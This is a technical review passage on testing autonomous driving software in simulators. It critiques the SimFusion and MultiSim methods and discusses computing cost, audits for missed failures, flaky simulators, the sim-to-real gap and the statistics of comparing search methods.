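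Sorokin and colleagues attribute SimFusion's gain over detailed-only testing to the classifier that chooses the simulator. To test this, they replaced the classifier with a random choice and changed nothing else. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version with Autoware Mini and 22% more with FrenetiX. Both differences were significant but small compared with the gain over detailed-only testing. If the 17% applies to the braking and cut-in tests combined, random choice found about 360 failures per pair of searches, compared with 424 for SimFusion and 205 for detailed-only testing. Random choice would then account for about 70% of the gain, and the share is about the same for the highway test. Most of the gain seems to come from mixing two simulators in one search, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it comes from learning where detailed runs are worthwhile. The paper doesn't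 explain why random mixing helps so much.

In the braking test, SimFusion's published run counts leave out at least some of the CARLA runs that confirmed failures. Over six searches, SimFusion evaluated 1,447 scenarios in CARLA (the detailed simulator) and 1,011 in the fast simulator, for a total of 2,458. It found 1,481 confirmed failures, more than the number of CARLA runs, so at least 34 must have come from the fast simulator and recurred in a later CARLA run. The paper says that its time per test leaves out these confirming runs as well.

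SimFusion's actual reduction in CARLA runs depends on how many confirming runs it needed. If 60% of the CARLA runs during the search failed, the same share as for all scenarios, about 610 failures came from the fast simulator, and each needed a confirming run in CARLA. SimFusion would then have used at least 2,060 CARLA runs, 5% fewer than the 2,160 in detailed-only testing, rather than the reported 33% fewer.

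So many real failures from the fast simulator would be surprising, though, because when the researchers searched with that simulator alone, 2.5% of runs were confirmed failures. At that rate, the 1,011 fast runs would have added about 25, and the total would fall short of 1,481 even if every CARLA run had failed. Either the classifier sent the fast simulator far more dangerous scenarios than those found by searching with that simulator alone, or the counts follow different rules. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

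In the cut-in test, the classifier may be learning mostly to predict which scenarios fail in CARLA. The search that used only the fast simulator found no confirmed failures in 3,675 runs. If the fast simulator almost never reproduces a CARLA failure, the two simulators disagree on nearly every scenario that fails in CARLA, so a classifier that predicts disagreement largely predicts failure. SimFusion would then send likely failures to CARLA and likely passes to the fast simulator. The failure rates are consistent with this, since about 81% of SimFusion's CARLA runs must have failed, compared with 40% in detailed-only testing.

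This weakens the argument that agreement is easier to learn than the behaviour of the driving software. The surrogate baseline predicted fitness values, which is harder than predicting a verdict. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained directly on CARLA's verdicts, like the one in INDAGO, but the experiment did not include one.

### Ranking values from two simulators

SimFusion's population contains fitness values from both simulators, and NSGA-II compares them directly. Suppose the car comes within 1.4 metres of a pedestrian in one braking scenario, run in CARLA, and within 0.8 metres in another, run in the fast simulator. If the car would have stayed three metres away had the second scenario run in CARLA, the search selects the wrong parent. The search can also discard a scenario that should have ranked first, because the car stops five metres short in the fast simulator but would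 have hit the pedestrian in CARLA.

Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can change the ranking. As partial reassurance, they report that the smallest distances in the two simulators are closer to each other when both runs fail than when both pass. This is weak evidence, because both simulators failed in only about ten of the 592 paired scenarios.

Two changes would reduce the problem. The search could use the classifier's paired training runs to fit the scale and correction from co-kriging, and then rank scenarios by estimated CARLA values instead of the fast simulator's raw values. Alternatively, it could rerun a scenario in CARLA before adding it to the archive, as NSGAII-SM does with predicted values. This would use some of the saved CARLA runs, but it would stop a scenario from becoming a parent just because the fast simulator overestimates its danger. Neither change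 would recover scenarios that the fast simulator wrongly rates as harmless.

### Failures that the fast simulator passed

To measure how reliable the routing was, Sorokin and colleagues took random scenarios from different stages of the six searches and ran each one in the simulator that had not yet run it. Where the classifier had predicted that the two simulators would agree, they disagreed on 24% of scenarios in the braking test and 23% in the highway test. A well-calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.8 should be wrong less than 20% of the time, so this one was overconfident. The paper reports a sample of ten scenarios per configuration, but ten scenarios cannot produce a rate of 24%, so the real sample was probably larger.

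In a separate audit for missed failures, the researchers took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the braking test and 16% in the highway test. The paper gives no sample size, so the margins of error are unknown.

If these rates apply to all the scenarios that passed in the fast simulator, the six braking searches found 1,481 failures and missed up to about 200, and the six highway searches found 263 and missed up to about 60. Testing only in the detailed simulator doesn't miss failures this way, but it found only 457 in the braking test and 97 in the highway test, so SimFusion still gives a tester far more failures to study. Its passes are much less trustworthy, however. In the braking test, a tester who assumed that a pass in the fast simulator meant the car handled the scenario safely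 would be wrong about one time in five.

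## Checking that the savings and the failures are real

SimFusion's gains over testing only in a detailed simulator depend on which runs a tester counts, as do the gains of every other method meant to reduce computing time. Papers include different parts of the computation in their totals and count failures in different ways. To compare methods, a tester needs one formula for computing time and a way to check both the failures a method reports and the scenarios it skips.

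### The full cost of a failure

The time that a method needs for each failure is

(T_train / k + T_search + T_confirm) / D.

T_train is the time to simulate the training scenarios and fit the models, and k is the number of searches that share them. T_search is the total time for one search, including the predictions, the search algorithm's own computing and the simulations it runs. T_confirm is the time to rerun reported failures in the reference simulator. D is the number of distinct failures per search that recur in that simulator.

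Leaving out T_train overstates the savings from any method that learns before it searches. On the braking test, for example, SimFusion's lead over detailed-only testing disappears if all the training is counted toward a single search.

Training saves time overall once k, the number of searches run before the surrogate goes out of date, exceeds T_train / S, where S is the time that each search saves. Testing with only the detailed simulator would need about 9.7 hours to find the 247 failures that SimFusion finds in three hours, so S is about 6.7 hours, and two searches save more than the 7.4 hours spent on training. NSGAII-SM saves much less time per search and needs fifty searches to make up for its training time. A method that learns from an agent's training log, as *DreamTest* does, needs no extra simulations for training, but T_train still includes the time to fit its models.

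The choice of D can matter just as much. In the braking test, detailed-only testing found 60% of the groups of similar failures and SimFusion found 94%. If these shares refer to all six searches together, SimFusion found 57% more groups per hour of search. Including the training time reduces that lead to 11%, although SimFusion still found more than twice as many failures per hour.

Time also depends on the computer, so it is hard for others to reproduce. Nejati and colleagues point out that the number of simulations does not have this problem, but it ignores differences in how long each step takes. If a paper reports both, readers can work out how long the method would take on their own machines.

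### Auditing the scenarios that a search skipped

Rerunning the failures that a search reports shows which ones are spurious, but not which failures the search missed. To find those, a tester has to simulate a random sample of the scenarios that the search discarded or counted as passes based on a prediction.

Suppose a share p of the discarded scenarios would fail. The probability that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

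p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the bound when the audit finds one miss, and how long the audit takes in the two detailed simulators from the SimFusion study.

| Random checks | 95% upper bound, no misses | 95% upper bound, one miss | Time for braking in CARLA (30 s per run) | Time for lane change in BeamNG (320 s per run) |
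|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 10 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 30 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.5 hours | 27 hours |

In CARLA, 60 checks add a sixth to a three-hour search. In BeamNG they take almost as long as the six-hour search itself.

A bound of 5% is weak if failures are rare. DreamTest's ranking search on the simulated car left about 2,950 roads unrun, of which perhaps 28 would have failed. More than half the time, 60 random checks would find none of these failures, and the tester could then conclude only that the search had missed no more than about 150. Checking the discarded scenarios with the lowest predicted distances first would probably find missed failures sooner, but the 3/n rule would not apply because the sample would not be random.

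Audits also need a stated sample size, which the SimFusion audit lacks. If its 20% miss rate in the braking test came from two misses in ten checks, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. With 20 misses in 100 checks, the range would be about 13% to 29%.

Even a large audit covers only scenarios that the search generated, not parts of the search space that the search never reached or inputs that the tester left out of the scenario model.

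### Simulators that change their verdict

A rerun can show whether a failure is real only if the simulator gives the same result each time. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), physics calculations, image rendering and processes running at the same time can all make the result vary, even though a fixed random seed and a deterministic physics engine should prevent this.

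*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports running random scenarios several times each in five set-ups, three with CARLA and two with BeamNG. A scenario is "hard flaky" if its verdict changes between runs, and its "soft flakiness" is the difference between its highest and lowest fitness values. Depending on the set-up and the requirement, verdicts changed for 1% to 74% of scenarios, and fitness values varied notably for 4% to 68%.

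In one scenario with the driving stack Pylot, the car avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in another, and both runs looked realistic. In a scenario with a simple feedback controller, the car drove normally in one run, but in another it left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building. Discarding obviously abnormal runs would remove the kind of variation seen with the feedback controller but not the kind seen with Pylot.

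Amini and colleagues also compared random testing that runs each scenario once with a version that runs it several times and keeps the worst result. The repeated version found between 12 and 888 more failures. Some increase is expected, because keeping the worst of several runs can only make a scenario look more dangerous. But a difference of hundreds of failures could easily hide a real difference between two search methods, or be mistaken for one.

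*Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) later found the same problem. A third of its CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

A search makes flakiness worse because it selects extreme results. If a scenario fails in one run out of five, a search may well keep it because of that one failure, and a single rerun to confirm the failure would pass 80% of the time. A stricter rule, such as requiring five failures in five reruns, would reject about 41% of scenarios that each fail 90% of the time, although such scenarios almost certainly expose a fault. Reporting the share of reruns that failed keeps more information than either rule.

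Repeatedly rerunning scenarios also takes a long time. Running each of SimFusion's 1,481 confirmed braking failures five times in CARLA would take about 62 hours, compared with 18 hours for the six searches that found them. Amini and colleagues reduced the need for reruns with classifiers that predict from a single run whether a scenario is flaky. On three set-ups, the classifiers reached F₁ scores of 82% to 96%, 13% to 31% better than a method that needs at least two runs. A tester could then rerun only the scenarios that the classifier flags.

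### Searching on two simulators at once

Running a scenario again in the same simulator cannot expose a failure that the simulator itself causes. Sorokin and colleagues therefore built MultiSim, which runs every scenario in two simulators during the search. Each road gets four fitness values:

- the car's largest distance from the lane centre in the first simulator
- the same distance in the second simulator
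- the difference between these two distances, which the search minimises
- the road's distance from roads already in the archive, which the search maximises.

Each search used two simulators and counted a road as a failure only if the car left its lane in both. The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, a convolutional network; ViT, which uses a transformer; and TCP, which also takes planned waypoints as input. They tried every pair of the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. They then grouped the failing roads by number of turns and sharpest bend, picked up to three roads from each group, and ran each road five times in the third simulator. They called a failure valid only if all five runs failed.

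On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches on a single simulator. An earlier method, which runs a separate search in each simulator and then exchanges the tests, reached 65%.

Part of the gap between 70% and 47% comes from how the comparison was designed. A road that fails in only one simulator counts against a single-simulator search, but MultiSim never reports it. MultiSim's advantage is smaller on a fairer measure, the number of valid failures found in the same time. For DAVE-2, no pair of simulators found significantly more valid failures than a single simulator, and the pair of BeamNG and Udacity found significantly fewer than either alone. The results were better for TCP, where two of the three pairs found more than most single simulators.

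The best pair of simulators also depended on the network, so a tester would not know in advance which pair to choose. BeamNG and Donkey together reached 99% for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 26% for TCP, where BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%.

The 99% may also be too high. The checks for BeamNG and Donkey took place in Udacity, where the car steers less sharply than in the other two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suggest this is why Udacity produced so many failures of its own. If the car fails easily in the simulator used for checking, almost any difficult road will count as a confirmed failure.

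MultiSim needs two runs for every scenario, so the researchers added a classifier that discards scenarios on which the simulators will probably disagree. They trained it on five finished searches and five extra searches that looked for disagreements. The table shows how many later searches it would take to make up for the time spent on the extra five, assuming that each had the usual time budget and that ordinary searches could have used that time instead.

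| Network | Valid failures per search, without → with classifier | Extra searching to train it | Searches needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 → 25.3 | 30 hours | 50 |
| ViT | 15.5 → 15.8 | 30 hours | about 260 |
| TCP | 4.1 → 8.3 | 17.5 hours | 5 |

The paper reports an average gain of 38%, nearly all of it from TCP. However, the results varied less from one search to the next with the classifier than without it, which is useful to a tester who can run only one search.

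### From the simulator to a real vehicle

Simulators that share the same simplifications can agree with each other and still be wrong about the road. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulated and real runs of a small physical car on indoor tracks with obstacles. It tested two kinds of driving software, a single network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it.

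They also tested two setups that combine simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the car uses its real sensors, and software adds virtual objects to their data. The table gives the number of failures out of the total number of runs.

| Software and track | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
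|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

For the camera network, the simulator showed failures that did not happen on the real track and missed every failure in the unfamiliar room. Mixed reality matched the real counts each time. The samples are small, however. If the modular software failed equally often in both settings, a split at least as uneven as four of eight against none of eight would still occur about 8% of the time.

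The researchers traced the modular software's real failures to its perception, because it completed all eight runs both in the simulator and on the track when they gave it the true positions of the obstacles. The simulated car also turned left more tightly, with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, but this did not cause any failures once the obstacle positions were correct.

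This fits what engineers at several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They judge a simulator's fidelity by its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. A tester using a surrogate trained on simulated camera images should therefore be more cautious than one testing only the planner.

A few studies use larger vehicles. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to drive forwards. The researchers used simulation to choose safe conditions, ran the manoeuvre under those conditions on a real car reversing at about 6 m/s, and compared the measurements with the simulator's predictions. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because in a real car more sideways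 acceleration produces more roll. Finding this defect required both the simulated and the real data. But the real runs covered only conditions where the simulator predicted success, so they cannot show whether it correctly predicts when the manoeuvre fails.

Little of the wider literature measures whether a test's verdict in simulation holds in reality. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) classified 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even these do not necessarily show which differences change a test's verdict. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also warn that results from scaled-down cars may not hold for full-size ones, which limits what the indoor experiment above can show.

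### What to count as one failure

Nejati and colleagues counted two failures as distinct in their studies if any input differed, but they now consider this inadequate in some situations. If a scene contains a second pedestrian far from the collision, each new position for that pedestrian counts as a distinct failure. A stricter definition requires a minimum number of inputs to differ, and continuous inputs to differ by more than a threshold. This removes most near-duplicates, but the thresholds depend on the system, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

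Invalid failures also inflate the failure count. Nejati and colleagues give the example of a car that exceeds the speed limit of the area its emergency brake was designed for. Correct input ranges would exclude this case.

Failures can also be grouped by how the car moved, but the number of groups then depends on the clustering method. *DreamTest* therefore divides the failures into k groups for every k from 2 to 40 and counts how many groups each search method reaches. Its lead held for almost every k, which is stronger evidence than a lead at one chosen value. MultiSim groups failures on a grid of turns and curvature whose cells are fixed in advance, so a method that finds many failures cannot influence where the groups lie. But the grid covers only the road's shape, so two failures with different causes can share a cell.

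The evenness of failures across groups can also be misleading, because a method that finds the same number of failures in each of two groups scores well even if it has missed twenty others. Sorokin and colleagues measured evenness for the braking test as entropy, where 100% is perfectly even. The search with a surrogate scored 91% and SimFusion 43%, although the surrogate search had reached 11% of the groups and SimFusion 94%.

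### Why measures of a Pareto front can mislead

Generational distance and spread depend on how many scenarios a Pareto front contains, as well as on how good they are. If a front has one scenario that lies exactly on the reference front, adding a second at a distance of 0.5 raises the generational distance from 0 to 0.25. If the front already had ten perfect scenarios, the same addition would raise it only to about 0.05. Spread can also differ between two sets of different sizes whose scenarios are equally far apart.

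This is why Nejati and colleagues prefer hypervolume for methods such as NSGAII-DT, whose populations grow or shrink during the search. Adding a scenario can never lower a front's hypervolume, but a larger archive has more chances to raise it.

None of the three measures shows whether the failures are real. In the MultiSim study, searches using one simulator and searches using two reached similar hypervolumes, but a much smaller share of the failures found with one simulator was valid.

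### Repeated searches and statistical tests

Only whole searches count as repetitions, because failures found in one search often descend from the same parent scenarios. SimFusion's six braking searches found 1,481 failures but provide only six observations. Nejati and colleagues consider even the 10 to 30 repetitions in the papers they reviewed rather low.

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test is a common way to compare two methods. It sorts the results of both in a single list and calculates how often chance alone would divide the ranks so unevenly if the methods were equally good. The Vargha–Delaney effect size, written Â₁₂, shows how large the difference is. If the methods ran m and n searches,

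Â₁₂ = (pairs where the first method is better + ½ · tied pairs) / (m · n).

A value of 0.5 means that neither method is ahead. By the usual convention, an effect is small from 0.56, medium from 0.64 and large from 0.71.

SimFusion's published counts illustrate both measures. In the braking test, its worst search found 166 failures and the best detailed-only search found 150. With six searches in each group, SimFusion's search found more failures in all 36 pairs, so Â₁₂ is 1. There are 924 ways to divide 12 ranks between two groups of six, and only two separate the groups completely, so p = 2/924 ≈ 0.002.

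The cut-in test is less clear:

- SimFusion: 142, 148, 181, 181, 197 and 215 failures
- detailed-only testing: 59, 111, 120, 135, 165 and 182 failures.

SimFusion wins 30 of the 36 pairs, so Â₁₂ is 0.83, a large effect. But 60 of the 924 ways to divide the 12 results into two groups of six are at least as uneven, which gives p ≈ 0.065 on the usual two-sided test. The paper reports the difference as significant at the 5% level, which is correct only for a one-sided test (p ≈ 0.03), which counts only results in SimFusion's favour. The difference may well be real, but six searches per method are too few to be confident.

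With three searches per method, even if every search with one method beats every search with the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, so no difference could be significant at the 5% level. Making many comparisons causes the opposite problem, since 100 tests between equally good methods would give about five significant differences by chance.

The right statistical test also depends on the experiment's design. If both methods start from the same random seeds or data splits, as in *DreamTest*, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the paired results and removes some of the variation between runs. An effect size of 1 can still reflect a small benefit, because finding one more failure in every pair gives the same value as finding a hundred more.

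### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The share of scenarios that failed was about three times as high in SimFusion's braking searches as in searches that used only the detailed simulator. Both tested the same driving software, so neither share measures how often the software fails. The searches are designed to find failures, and a better search produces a higher share of them.

Random sampling removes this bias but gives only the share of the search space that fails. Real traffic does not spread evenly over that space. To estimate failures in use, a tester would need

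failures per kilometre = (encounters per kilometre) · Σ p_use(x) · P(failure | x),

where p_use(x) is the share of real encounters that match scenario x. Suppose a car meets a crossing pedestrian once every 50 kilometres, and one such encounter in 10,000 falls in a region where the software always fails. It would then fail about once every 500,000 kilometres. That number stays the same whether a search finds ten failures in the region or a thousand, and whether the region fills 1% or 10% of the search space.

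Estimating p_use requires traffic data, which are scarcest for rare encounters. Testing on real roads avoids the estimate but requires driving very long distances. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 150 million kilometres, a car would have to drive about 450 million kilometres without one to show, by the 3/n rule and with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was no higher. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also say that hundreds of millions of kilometres are needed.

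Failure counts are not a safe way to rank two versions of the same software either. An update might remove several small failing regions that the search rarely reached and slightly enlarge one that it finds easily. The next search would probably report more failures, even though the new version might fail less often on the road. Rerunning the old failing scenarios on the new version shows which failures the update fixed, and running both versions on a random sample of scenarios from a fixed distribution gives a fairer comparison.
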